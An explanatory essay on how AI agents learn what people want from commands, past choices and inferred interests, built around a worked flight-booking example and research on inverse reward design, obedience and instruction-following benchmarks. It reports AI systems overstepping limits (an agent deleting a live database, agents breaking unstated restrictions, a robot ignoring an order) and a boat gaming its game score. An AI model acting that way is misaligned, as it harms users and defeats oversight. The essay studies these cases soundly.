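# Commands, Revealed Preferences and Deduced Interests: How an AI System Can Learn What a Person Wants, and Which Source Is Easiest to Approximate

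## Instructions, choices and interests as sources about what a person wants

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as booking a trip or paying a bill. To act well, it needs to estimate what the person wants. It can base that estimate on three broad sources, or *input channels*: the person's instructions, their earlier choices, and what it can work out to be good for them from general knowledge and facts about their life. The channels often agree, but when they conflict, the agent's designers must decide how far it should rely on each. This is a question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to pursue.

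A traveller might ask an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., without mentioning that she would hate a very long layover. Such requests are now ordinary. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants.

Her words supply two cities and a criterion, price. Even the cities need some interpreting. American Airlines has advertised round trips between Washington and "Melbourne" from $237, but that Melbourne is in Florida. If she means the Australian one, no agent can spare her a layover altogether, because Kayak lists no direct flights between the two cities, and the cheapest round trip on its page makes two stops. What remains open is how long she has to wait, and at what price. Suppose the agent finds one ticket at $900 with a nineteen-hour wait and another at $1,050 with a three-hour wait.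 (These fares, and the others below, are invented.)

The request favours the $900 ticket. Her past bookings may favour the other one, if she has paid extra for short connections before. General knowledge also bears on the choice. Most people lose sleep when they spend a night in an airport chair and are worse off the next day, and $150 matters much more to someone who is short of money than to someone who is not. To apply this to her, the agent needs some facts about her health, her finances and what she has to do in Washington.

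### Definitions

An *explicit command* is an instruction, in words or code, that tells a system to do something. "Book the cheapest flight" is a command, and a system that follows it literally books the $900 ticket. The *intention* behind a command is what the person meant to achieve by giving it, in this case presumably a cheap trip she could tolerate.

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that psychologists distinguish preferences from desires, which have a single object. For example, wanting to get to Washington is a desire, while ranking a three-hour wait above a nineteen-hour one is a preference.

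A *stated preference* is a person's own report of what they prefer or care about, whether or not it asks for an action. Suppose the traveller once wrote in her profile that she will not wait more than ten hours. This is not a command, but it rules out the $900 ticket and favours one at $980 with a nine-hour wait. Stated preferences can also be long. A prompt in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) describes what a traveller wants from a weekend trip from Chicago to New York: any Friday departure must be after 12:30 p.m., direct flights are strongly preferred, and price matters only in choosing among flights that meet every other condition. In a hurried command, "cheapest" may well be shorthand for a similar list.

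A *revealed preference* is a ranking that an observer attributes to a person because it fits their choices. If our traveller has never accepted a wait of more than four hours, an observer would infer that she prefers the $1,050 ticket, whatever she wrote in her profile.

An *informed preference* is what a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. The textbook chapter *Preferences* calls much the same thing "idealized preferences". Suppose the first leg of the $1,050 trip usually lands so late that passengers miss the connection, but the traveller does not know this. If she did, she would take a $1,090 ticket with a five-hour wait.

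An *interest* is what is good for a person, whether or not they want it. The $1,090 flight lands at dawn before a long day of meetings. She knows how this will affect her, but she wants one more evening with friends in Melbourne. A flight the day before, at $1,150, would let her sleep and be better for her health. If her health matters more here than the evening and the $60, the earlier flight is in her interest.

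So each of the five notions (command, stated preference, revealed preference, informed preference, interest) leads to a different ticket for the same traveller, though on real trips all five would rarely differ.

The last of these distinctions is contested. Franklin and colleagues observe that many fields treat respecting a person's idealised preferences as the way to serve that person's interest, which would leave no gap between the $1,090 ticket and the $1,150 one. They also point out that someone has to choose the conditions under which a preference counts as ideal, such as calm reflection, full information and plenty of time, and that this choice is itself a preference about preferences. Some people feel that their true wishes come out in the heat of the moment. Whether interests reduce to informed preferences depends on one's theory of well-being. Either way, the two need separate names,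 because a person can know all the facts and still choose what is bad for them.

### Utility functions and Bayesian updating

To compare tickets, a program needs something it can calculate with. A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. (When engineers train an AI system on such a function, or the system infers one, the usual name is *reward function*.) A simple one for the traveller adds to the fare a charge for every hour of waiting and puts a minus sign in front:

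utility = −(fare + *w* × hours of waiting)

Here *w* is the number of dollars she would pay to avoid an hour in the terminal. If *w* is $5, the nineteen-hour ticket scores −995 and the three-hour ticket −1,065, so the cheaper ticket is better. If *w* is $20, the scores are −1,280 and −1,110, so the three-hour ticket is better. The two tickets tie at about $9.40 an hour, which is the $150 difference in fare divided by the sixteen hours saved. Her command, read literally, sets *w* to zero. A past choice between two such tickets would show only whether her *w* is above or below $9.40, so it would not distinguish $10 from $100.

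The agent does not know *w*, so it has to guess and then improve the guess. *Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for doing this. The agent starts with a degree of belief in each possibility. When it observes something new, it works out how probable that observation would be under each possibility, then shifts its belief proportionally towards the possibilities that made the observation more probable.

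Suppose the agent considers two types of traveller, patient (*w* = $5) and impatient (*w* = $20), and initially thinks they are equally likely. People don't choose with perfect consistency, so suppose also that an impatient traveller pays for the shorter wait eight times in ten and a patient one two times in ten. The agent finds an old booking in which she paid for the shorter wait. This is four times as likely if she is impatient, so the odds that she is impatient rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. A second such booking raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent.

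The next evidence is her request for the "cheapest" flight. If patient travellers use that word twice as often as impatient ones, the odds that she is impatient halve to 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89 per cent. The calculation treats her request as evidence, just as it does her bookings, and its result depends on the even odds assumed at the start and on the assumptions about how each type of traveller chooses and speaks.

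In the flight experiment of *Value of Information* (2026), a language model sees earlier rounds in which a user picked one of three flights, and it must choose for the same user in a new round. In another prompt, the model must estimate the "posterior distribution" over some feature of the user, meaning its updated degrees of belief about that feature. The model can also ask the user one multiple-choice question about a single aspect of their preferences.

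### Evidence and target

An agent that "goes by" a person's choices may be using them as evidence, or its target (what it is meant to achieve) may be to satisfy the preferences they reveal. People often confuse the two. An agent could study the traveller's bookings solely to understand what she meant by "cheapest", in which case its evidence is her choices and its target is her intention. Another agent could use the same bookings as evidence of her income, and so of how much the $150 matters to her welfare, which makes her interest its target.

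Systems can also use different kinds of evidence to learn about the same target. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, the model reads a written statement of a traveller's preferences, while in *Value of Information* it sees a record of choices. *UserBench*, a test by Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), has the same target but gives the agent only hints. A simulated user gives the bare details of a trip and withholds its preferences, which come from a set of 82 about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. When the agent asks about the right subject, the user answers indirectly. One who wants direct flights, for example, might talk about keeping a packed schedule. In the main version of the test, the mid-2025 model that was best at drawing out preferences uncovered about 26 per cent of them by asking. Newer models have replaced all of those from mid-2025, so the figure is of historical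 interest. The design still shows that an agent can have a definite target but little evidence about it.

The traveller produces the evidence in the first two channels herself, by typing commands and making bookings. Her interests must be inferred from other data, such as what lost sleep does to people, how old she is and what she can afford. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that scientists cannot observe interests directly, though they can collect data on what people believe makes their lives go well and on what actually does. The third channel is therefore knowledge that bears on the person's interests, and a *deduced interest* is what the system concludes from general knowledge of people and facts about this person.

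An agent can use a channel to learn about targets other than the one it seems made for. Knowing that most people hate spending nineteen hours in a terminal helps the agent guess what this traveller prefers, even before it considers what is good for her. Her insistence on the cheapest fare may mean that money is tight, which affects what is in her interest.

Unlike choices and interests, commands give permission as well as information. An agent may conclude from a user's past bookings that she would gladly pay another $150, but she has not authorised it to spend the money. If the agent treats her words purely as evidence, it will override them whenever the rest of the record outweighs them. Whether it should do so depends on what it is meant to aim for, and more data about her will not settle that.

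### Gabriel's six targets

The division into commands, choices and interests doesn't come from any one author. The nearest standard account is Gabriel's, which discusses six possible targets for an AI system to align with. The right-hand column below adds the evidence that a system pursuing each target would mainly have to rely on.

| Target | What the system does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Commands, taken literally |
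| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Commands, with choices and general knowledge as aids to reading them |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Choices |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Choices and stated preferences, corrected for facts the person lacked |
| Interests | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | Knowledge of people in general and of this person |
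| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Moral beliefs, which none of the three channels supplies by itself |

The targets are ordered so that each is meant to repair a fault in an earlier one. Instructions fail when they are taken too literally, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Following intentions avoids this, but a person can intend something foolish or harmful, and a fast-moving system will face choices about which nobody has formed an intention. A system can follow revealed preferences without waiting for orders, although people also choose things that harm them. Informed preferences correct what the system observes for mistakes that come from ignorance and bad reasoning, but on Hume's view of reason a fully informed person can still want to harm themselves or others. A system that serves interests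 would not assist in self-harm, but theft might be in someone's interest, and that would not entitle them to steal.

This is why the last item is values, which also concern other people. In November 2026 United Airlines barred AI agents from booking for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. In the flight example, a United fare might satisfy the traveller's command, preferences and interests, but the agent would still have to take the ban into account. Gabriel favours principles that combine some direction by the person with objective limits, and he acknowledges that this leaves open whose principles they should be.

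The table has no row for stated preferences. Gabriel remarks that the most developed accounts of alignment with preferences are based on behaviour rather than expressed opinion, so a statement like "I hate long layovers" counts only indirectly, as help in interpreting a command or as a starting point for working out an informed preference. This leaves a gap for systems that people talk to all day.

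Writers on AI safety also use a plainer division between doing what I say, what I mean, what I should have said and meant, and what is best for me. The first, second and fourth match Gabriel's instructions, intentions and interests. The third is close to informed preferences, but it corrects the instruction instead of the ranking. In the traveller's case, it is what she would have typed if she had known about the nineteen hours.

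AI companies combine several items from such lists. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith name five things to attend to in a request: the immediate desire, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", the final goal behind it, background standards, the person's autonomy, and their long-term well-being. Background standards are those a person might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals, and could include an aversion to long layovers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise refers to the letter and spirit of instructions, and calls for a model working as an agent to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects.

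*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) offers a formula that combines the targets more closely. An assistant is aligned with a user when it benefits the user, when the user asks for the benefit, and in the way the user expects. Such an assistant would wait for a command before helping and use the person's interests to determine what counts as help. It would not move the traveller to an earlier flight for the sake of her sleep unless she asked. The formula gives less guidance on how to weigh her sleep against her $150, since both belong to her interests, and Gabriel and colleagues warn that the elements of well-being can conflict.

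They also think that considering only one user and one assistant leaves out too much, because developers and the rest of society have claims as well. An agent that steered the traveller towards the fare with the highest commission would favour its developer at her expense. Combining many people's wishes is another problem. Two passengers on the same booking may rank the five tickets in opposite orders, and an agent that knew both rankings exactly would still need a rule for deciding whose should count.

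## Explicit commands and what they leave unsaid

A command gives an agent both information about what a person wants and permission to act on it. People mostly permit what they want, so the difference rarely matters, but it does when someone orders something the agent predicts they will regret.

### Evidence without permission

The agent had put the odds at 8 to 1 that the traveller flying from Melbourne to Washington is impatient, meaning that she would pay $20 rather than $5 to avoid an hour's wait. It now shows her both tickets, $900 with a nineteen-hour wait and $1,050 with a three-hour wait, and she tells it to book the first. If a patient traveller makes this choice eight times in ten and an impatient one two times in ten, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and the agent's average estimate of an hour's worth to her is $15. At that rate the $900 ticket costs her the equivalent of $1,185 and the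 other $1,095, so an agent that treated her order purely as evidence would buy the $1,050 ticket she had just turned down.

The agent might be right that she will sit in the terminal at three in the morning wishing she had paid the extra $150. But she authorised a payment of $900 for one particular ticket. Data from a thousand more past bookings would make the agent surer of her regret without changing what she authorised.

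Permission to book does not require the agent to book, so an agent that declines and tells her why stays within its authority, even if it lets her down. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) retells a story by Cohen and Levesque about a household robot called Willie, which agrees to fetch a beer, never brings it, and explains twenty minutes later that it decided to do something else. The owner sends it back to the manufacturer. Slavkovik and colleagues want machines to be able to reach the right decision on their own, but they also hold that such machines exist to do people's bidding, and that some refusals will be mistakes that the operator should not accept.

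An order can also be excellent evidence of what a person wants and still carry little authority. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), which deals with robots in a home for the elderly, gives the example of a resident with a mental condition who asks for a knife in the dining room. The resident clearly wants the knife, but that may not be reason enough to hand it over. The proposed robot should "intelligently disobey" requests with bad implications, but also respect the resident's autonomy and suggest another solution where it can.

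A commenter called avturchin, writing under Shah's *Do what we mean vs. do what we say* (2018), a short essay on AI alignment, argues that a model of someone's preferences can't replace their permission, because people value making the choice themselves. In avturchin's example, someone who likes apples and oranges equally asks a robot for an apple, and a robot that served the preferences it had on record could bring half of each. Another commenter answers that a robot with a good enough model would have known that the person would choose an apple this time. One might add that permission is itself something people have preferences about, so such a model would cover it too. A better model would correct the robot's prediction, but a robot that predicts the choice perfectly and never waits for it still takes that choice away from the person.

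How far an authorisation reaches depends on what the command specifies. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) borrow a standard from computer security, where a decision to grant access must consider four things: who is asking, what action they want, on which object, and in what environment. "Book the cheapest flight" names an action and leaves the agent to find the object. Leaving out the environment can cause severe damage, as in a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. A coding agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. Its instruction did not restrict it to that copy, and it deleted the company's live database along with backups.

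### Where words and intentions part

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard leaving things out as a common feature of human language. Commands share this feature. *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "specification problem" for the difficulty of conveying an intention when a user's input may be ambiguous, incomplete or wrong.

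Some commands name a stand-in for the goal, as King Midas's wish did. Gabriel recounts a modern example in which researchers trained a boat in the computer game CoastRunners to maximise its score. The boat went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The score presumably looked like a reasonable thing to ask for because scoring points and racing well go together in ordinary play.

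Other commands omit conditions that seem too obvious to mention. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, give the example of a user who tells a phone assistant to delete old documents to free up space. The user does not mean to include files from a current project or files with no backup. Deleting the largest old files would free the most space but might destroy irreplaceable work. The user would agree to these exceptions at once if asked, so there is a definite intention for the assistant to find.

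That is not so when something happens that the speaker did not foresee. Dorsa Sadigh, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that she often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled in the road. The car was avoiding a moving object, as its programmers had told it to, but the object was something like a plastic bag in the wind. Perhaps no programmer had ever intended anything about plastic bags. In such a case the system cannot recover an intention from the words and has to work from the purpose behind them.

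Human listeners fill gaps like these all the time, and the philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how they do it. As *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) summarises it, a hearer interprets a phrase by comparing it with what the speaker could have said instead. "Some of the apples are red" does not strictly imply that some are not red, but it usually conveys this, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said "all". Later researchers turned this idea into a two-stage calculation. They first model a speaker who chooses words to convey a meaning to a listener who takes everything literally, then infer which meaning that speaker probably had, given the words chosen.

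The traveller could easily have added "with a short wait" to her request, so if she was thinking about waits, her silence probably means that she doesn't mind waiting. But if long waits never crossed her mind, the agent can't infer from her silence whether she would mind one.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built that distinction into a method for robots. In 2017, people usually directed a learning robot by writing a formula for its reward function, and the robot then pursued the highest score. *Inverse Reward Design* proposes treating the formula, which the designer wrote with certain situations in mind, as evidence of what the designer wants.

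In their running example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and writes a formula for them. When the robot later reaches lava, the formula has no sensible value for it, so a robot that maximises the formula may drive into it.

The inference uses the Bayesian updating described earlier (∝ means "is proportional to"):

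P(true objective | stated objective) ∝ P(stated objective | true objective) × P(true objective)

The new part is the middle term, the probability that a designer with a given true objective would write this particular formula:

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × *V*)

*V* measures how well the robot would do by the true objective if it pursued the stated one in the situations the designer had in mind. The higher β is, the more reliably the designer picks a formula that works; at zero, the designer picks at random. Alice's familiar world has no lava, so a formula that leaves lava out works equally well whether she dreads it or doesn't care about it. Her formula is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

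The same calculation works for the traveller. The agent considers two possible true objectives, one where she doesn't mind waiting and one where she would pay up to $20 to avoid each hour of it, and starts by treating them as equally likely. It also considers two commands she might have given, "cheapest" and "cheapest, counting each hour of waiting as $20".

In the first case, she normally flies from Melbourne to Sydney, always direct, and asks for the "cheapest" flight out of habit. Both commands lead to the same booking on that route, so neither kind of traveller has a reason to prefer one wording. Each says "cheapest" half the time, so hearing the word leaves the odds even.

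Now imagine that she had studied the two Washington tickets before she spoke. "Cheapest" gets her the $900 ticket, and the longer command gets her the $1,050 one. If she doesn't mind waiting, the first result is better for her by $150. If her hours are worth $20, the second is better by $170. With β set at 0.01 per dollar, the formula gives these figures:

| What she had in mind | Chance of saying "cheapest" if waiting costs her nothing | Chance if an hour costs her $20 | Probability, once she has said it, that an hour costs her $20 |
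|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flights only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The two Washington tickets | 82% | 15% | 16% |

In the first case, the agent's average estimate is $10 an hour, which makes the ticket with the three-hour wait better by $10. In the second case, the estimate is about $3 an hour, which makes the nineteen-hour ticket better by roughly $99. Which ticket is better by the agent's estimate therefore depends on which flights she was picturing when she said the word.

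Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps. Alice designed her formula for a map that was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map had lava on 5 per cent of its squares. They counted how often the robot drove onto lava. Their robot drew a sample of objectives that were plausible given Alice's formula and planned for the worst of them, whereas the traveller's agent uses averages. It avoided lava far better than a robot that followed the formula literally, even in a version where it had no lava detector and received each square only as a list of 50 numbers. Both robots did much worse when the formula depended on a classifier that had categories only for grass, dirt and targets, since the classifier could label lava as a target before any planning began.

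The method makes a robot plan for the worst, so it avoids everything unfamiliar, including, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit, a giant pot of gold. The method also requires a lot of information in advance. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the inference takes as known, including the full set of formulas the designer could have written and the way the robot turns a formula into behaviour. The alternatives are few for a designer choosing weights for three kinds of terrain, but not for a person speaking English. Another follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), made the designer's work easier by letting people write a separate formula for each of several environments and combining them all as observations. Most people now direct AI systems in ordinary language instead of formulas, but the central point still applies, because an instruction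 in English also comes from someone who was picturing some situations and not others.

### Should robots be obedient?

If commands are only evidence of what a person wants, a system that reasons well should sometimes disobey them. By 1970, programmers had software called "Do What I Mean" that did this in a limited way, correcting their coding errors by guessing what they meant. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when such disobedience helps the person.

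In one model, a human gives an order at every step, and the robot carries it out or does something else. The human knows how much each feature of an action matters, but the robot has to learn this from the orders. The human sometimes makes mistakes, though serious ones are rarer than minor ones. An obedient robot follows every order, including the mistaken ones. An inferring robot keeps estimating what the human cares about and takes the action that its current estimate ranks highest.

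Milli and colleagues proved that the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the human never errs. The inferring robot sees every order and can always follow the latest one, so it departs from an order only when everything it has learned makes another action look better. In their simulations, with ten possible actions and ten features, the inferring robot's advantage grew as it learned, until it followed an order only when that was the best action available. More error-prone humans gained more in the long run, but the robot took longer to learn from them because their orders were less informative.

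All of this assumes that the robot's model contains everything the human cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed features from the model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. For example, a travel agent's model might cover only fares and waits. The traveller orders a $1,200 ticket with a five-hour wait because the cheaper routes pass through a country for which she has no transit visa. A $1,050 ticket with a three-hour wait looks better to the agent however it values her time, so it will always treat her order as a mistake and override it. Superfluous features did much less damage. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that simply obeyed.

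They also proposed a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks how many of them its model can account for. If too many look like errors, it is more likely that the model is missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. They advised aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders but, in the meantime, erring on the side of obedience.

The proof has a limitation that better models would not remove. It counts only the value of what the robot does, so overruling the human carries no penalty in itself. By that measure, the agent that buys the $1,050 ticket against the traveller's order has done well if it is right about what she wants. Someone who thinks that orders also carry authority will want that authority represented separately. Shah suggests doing this by adding a part that does what people say to a core that does what they mean. Such a system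 would shut down on request even when the core was certain that the request was a mistake. This would also help if the core had learned the wrong thing, because its certainty would then be least reliable.

### Following what the user states

Current language models have no explicit formula for a user's wishes, so researchers give them commands and measure how they respond. Obedience is easiest to measure when a short program can check it, as with a word limit. An early test of this kind, IFEval, appeared in 2023 with 25 types of instruction, and leading models now score close to its maximum. Part of that success came from familiarity with the types of instruction tested. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) tried new types and found that most models had overfitted to a small set, so their skill did not carry over well to others.

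Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *ComplexIF*. They built 1,245 conversations in which a user makes four to ten requests and, along the way, imposes one to three checkable constraints, such as using each of several keywords a set number of times. The final answer must satisfy all the constraints. To make sure this was possible, they kept only conversations in which a strong model had succeeded at least once in eight attempts.

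The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4 per cent of the conversations, and the average was 25.1 per cent. The average fell from 33.4 per cent with one constraint to 20.5 per cent with two and 12.5 per cent with three, a drop of about two-fifths each time. Models broke constraints from the opening request no more often than recent ones, so forgetting was not the cause. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores matter less than how they fall as constraints are added.

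These figures make models sound worse at following orders than most users find them, perhaps because people seldom need a keyword at an exact position in a sentence. In the second half of the test, Xu and colleagues used more natural instructions, such as keeping up the persona of a tour guide, and had other language models judge the answers. The tested models satisfied 90.6 per cent of these individual requirements. But a typical task had nearly seven requirements, as real requests often do, and even the best model satisfied all of them in only 76.5 per cent of tasks.

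Programs can check only what appears in a model's answer. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't show whether the model obeyed an instruction about method, such as "read each file individually".

### Supplying what the user leaves out

A model that follows every stated instruction may still miss requirements that nobody states. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and compared how often models met each one when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their absolute scores are out of date. When a prompt stated a single requirement, models met it 98.7 per cent of the time. When a prompt omitted a requirement, accuracy was 22.6 per cent lower on average than when the prompt included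 it.

Results varied widely around that average. In 41.1 per cent of cases the models met an unstated requirement almost without fail. They did best on matters of format, such as opening with a summary, and worst on requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. They were also less stable at guessing unstated requirements than at following explicit ones. One update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce skimmable text when nobody had asked for it.

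Putting every requirement into the prompt did not solve the problem. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 85.0 per cent when the prompt stated 19 requirements together. Most people would also struggle to write that many.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models as agents on 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The phone is playing in stereo with the balance pushed far to the right, so the agent also has to switch to mono and centre the balance, or one listener will hear very little. The agent can find this out by checking the settings. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of scenarios. Agents commonly failed because they acted without looking around first.

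Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any scenario that all the leading models passed, so their test contains only hard cases and doesn't show that agents misread half of what people ask of them. On *ComplexIF*, letting one model reason at length before it answered raised its success with stated constraints from 22.3 to 37.6 per cent. On the unstated requirements in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test, extended reasoning added about 1.5 points for two models and nothing, or less, for the others. The two tests used different models, so the comparison only suggests that meeting stated constraints and meeting unstated ones are different abilities. Thinking longer can help a model check a draft against a list of constraints, but it can't reveal a phone setting that the model never looked at.

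The outcome of a task also depends on which part of the command is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 computer tasks, each with a complete version and others that leave something vague or omit it. It tested five models from 2026, each with four harnesses (the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions), in 20,160 runs. To pass, a run had to finish the task as originally intended and respect the original restrictions, even if the agent hadn't been told of them.

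| Version of the task | Finished the work | Kept to the restrictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row needs careful reading because Huang and colleagues supplied tools that broke the restrictions, and agents that asked a question got no reply. Some of the omitted rules may have been impossible to guess, and breaking an unstated rule is not always a failure of understanding. The contrast between the rows is still important. When the goal is missing, the work usually remains undone and the user can see that something went wrong, but when a restriction is missing, agents finish as often as ever and the user can't tell from the completed job what they did to finish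 it.

Ji and colleagues tested whether agents stay within what a command authorises. They wrote 69 software maintenance tasks based on real incidents and tool behaviour, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, and phrased each in 32 ways. The wording varied in how clearly it named the action and the object, and in whether it suggested that a mistake would affect a contained test system or a shared one, but the system itself stayed the same. When agents acted, they touched something they should have left alone or did more than the task required in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the agent. Of the changes in wording, vague references to the object, such as "the old one" where several things were old, most increased the chance that agents would act on the wrong target. Agents were barely less willing to act when the wording suggested that a mistake would be far-reaching.

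The agents in that experiment acted without asking anyone for confirmation. Confirmation would supply the authority that a vague command lacks, if people read what they approve. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of the permission requests they see.

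## Revealed preferences and the limits of inferring wants from behaviour

Users who approve nearly all of a coding agent's permission requests may trust the agent, or they may have stopped reading. Their clicks look the same either way. An agent that infers what people want from their behaviour often has this problem, because it sees only their choices, which depend on their beliefs and how well they choose as well as on what they want.

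### The weak axiom and Afriat's theorem

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the theory of revealed preference in 1938. He wanted an account of consumers that relied on what they buy and made no claims about the satisfaction they get from it. If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they have revealed a preference for the bundle they bought.

Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference* requires that a person whose choices reveal a preference for one bundle over another never reveal the opposite preference. Suppose our traveller buys breakfast at the airport two days running. On Monday, a coffee costs $1 and a pastry $2. She buys one coffee and two pastries for $5, when two coffees and one pastry would have cost $4. On Tuesday, a coffee costs $2 and a pastry $1. She buys two coffees and one pastry for $5, when Monday's breakfast would have cost $4. Her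 choices violate the axiom because on each day she could have afforded the breakfast she chose on the other.

She has now chosen each breakfast over the other. Indifference between them can't explain this, because the cheaper one would have left her a dollar to spend on something extra. So if she always prefers more to less, no fixed ranking fits her choices on both days. She may have been hungrier on Monday, or misread a price on Tuesday. The axiom shows that her choices are inconsistent, but not which breakfast she really preferred.

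The weak axiom compares bundles two at a time, so it misses longer cycles, such as when someone reveals a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a record of purchases contains no preference cycles if and only if there is a utility function that always rises with more goods and under which every purchase was the best one affordable at the time (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

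A computer can check this quickly by looking for a utility level for each purchase and a positive number λ for each day, roughly what an extra dollar was worth to the buyer. Any other bundle in the record can be better than that day's purchase by at most λ times its extra cost. On Monday, two coffees and one pastry cost $1 less than the one coffee and two pastries she bought, so they must be worse by at least Monday's λ. On Tuesday, the same reasoning makes one coffee and two pastries worse by at least Tuesday's λ. Each bundle would have to be worse than the other, so no such utility function exists.

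A record of choices that passes the test will normally fit many different utility functions. The theorem rules out some records only because it assumes that people prefer more to less. Without that assumption, Dziewulski and colleagues point out, any record fits a constant utility function, which describes someone who doesn't care what they get.

### The noisy-choice rule

Since real people are not perfectly consistent, researchers usually assume that choice is partly random. The most common version is the noisy-choice rule:

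P(option) ∝ exp(*b* × utility of the option)

Inverse reward design applies the same rule to a designer choosing a formula. It uses *b* instead of β to measure how reliably the person picks the better option.

According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this rule separately, and they interpret the randomness differently. Economists usually assume that the person always picks the best option, for reasons partly hidden from the observer. Some machine-learning methods treat the randomness as error. Although the formula is the same, an agent that treats an odd booking as a mistake has a reason to correct it, while one that suspects a hidden reason should leave it alone.

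Suppose the traveller has often chosen between a $900 ticket and a $1,050 one that saves her sixteen hours of waiting, and has bought the $1,050 ticket 80 per cent of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so exp(*b* × gap) = 4, where the gap is how much better the $1,050 ticket is for her. The product *b* × gap is therefore ln 4, or about 1.39, but her choices don't determine *b* and the gap separately. A small gap with reliable choice fits as well as a large gap with noisy choice. A negative *b* also fits, in which case the $1,050 ticket is worse for her.

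| Reliability *b*, per dollar | How much better the $1,050 ticket is for her | Value of avoiding an hour's wait | Chance she picks the short wait if it costs $200 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $14 | $10.20 | 3% |
| 0.01 | $139 | $18.00 | 71% |
| −0.01 | −$139 | $0.70 | 87% |

In the bottom row she hardly minds waiting and usually picks the ticket she likes less.

The last column shows how more data can help. The three rows agree when the shorter wait costs $150 extra but not when it costs $200, so an agent that saw her respond to various fares could tell them apart. This works only because the utility function is based on the assumption that she would rather keep her money. Without that assumption, she could also be a fourth kind of traveller, who has a *b* of −0.01 and enjoys waiting and paying, each as much as the traveller in the middle row dislikes it. This traveller picks against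 her own wishes as reliably as the middle traveller follows hers, so the two make the same choices at every fare.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. It deals with sequences of actions, where each step affects which options come next.

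A common method starts with a guess at the weights in the reward function, such as the penalty for an hour of waiting. It predicts how someone with those weights would behave under the noisy-choice rule, taking later consequences into account, and compares the prediction with the person's recorded behaviour. If the prediction is twelve hours per trip in terminals and the traveller actually spends four, the method increases the penalty for waiting and tries again, until the totals match.

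The method can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. They know of no larger published real-world use.

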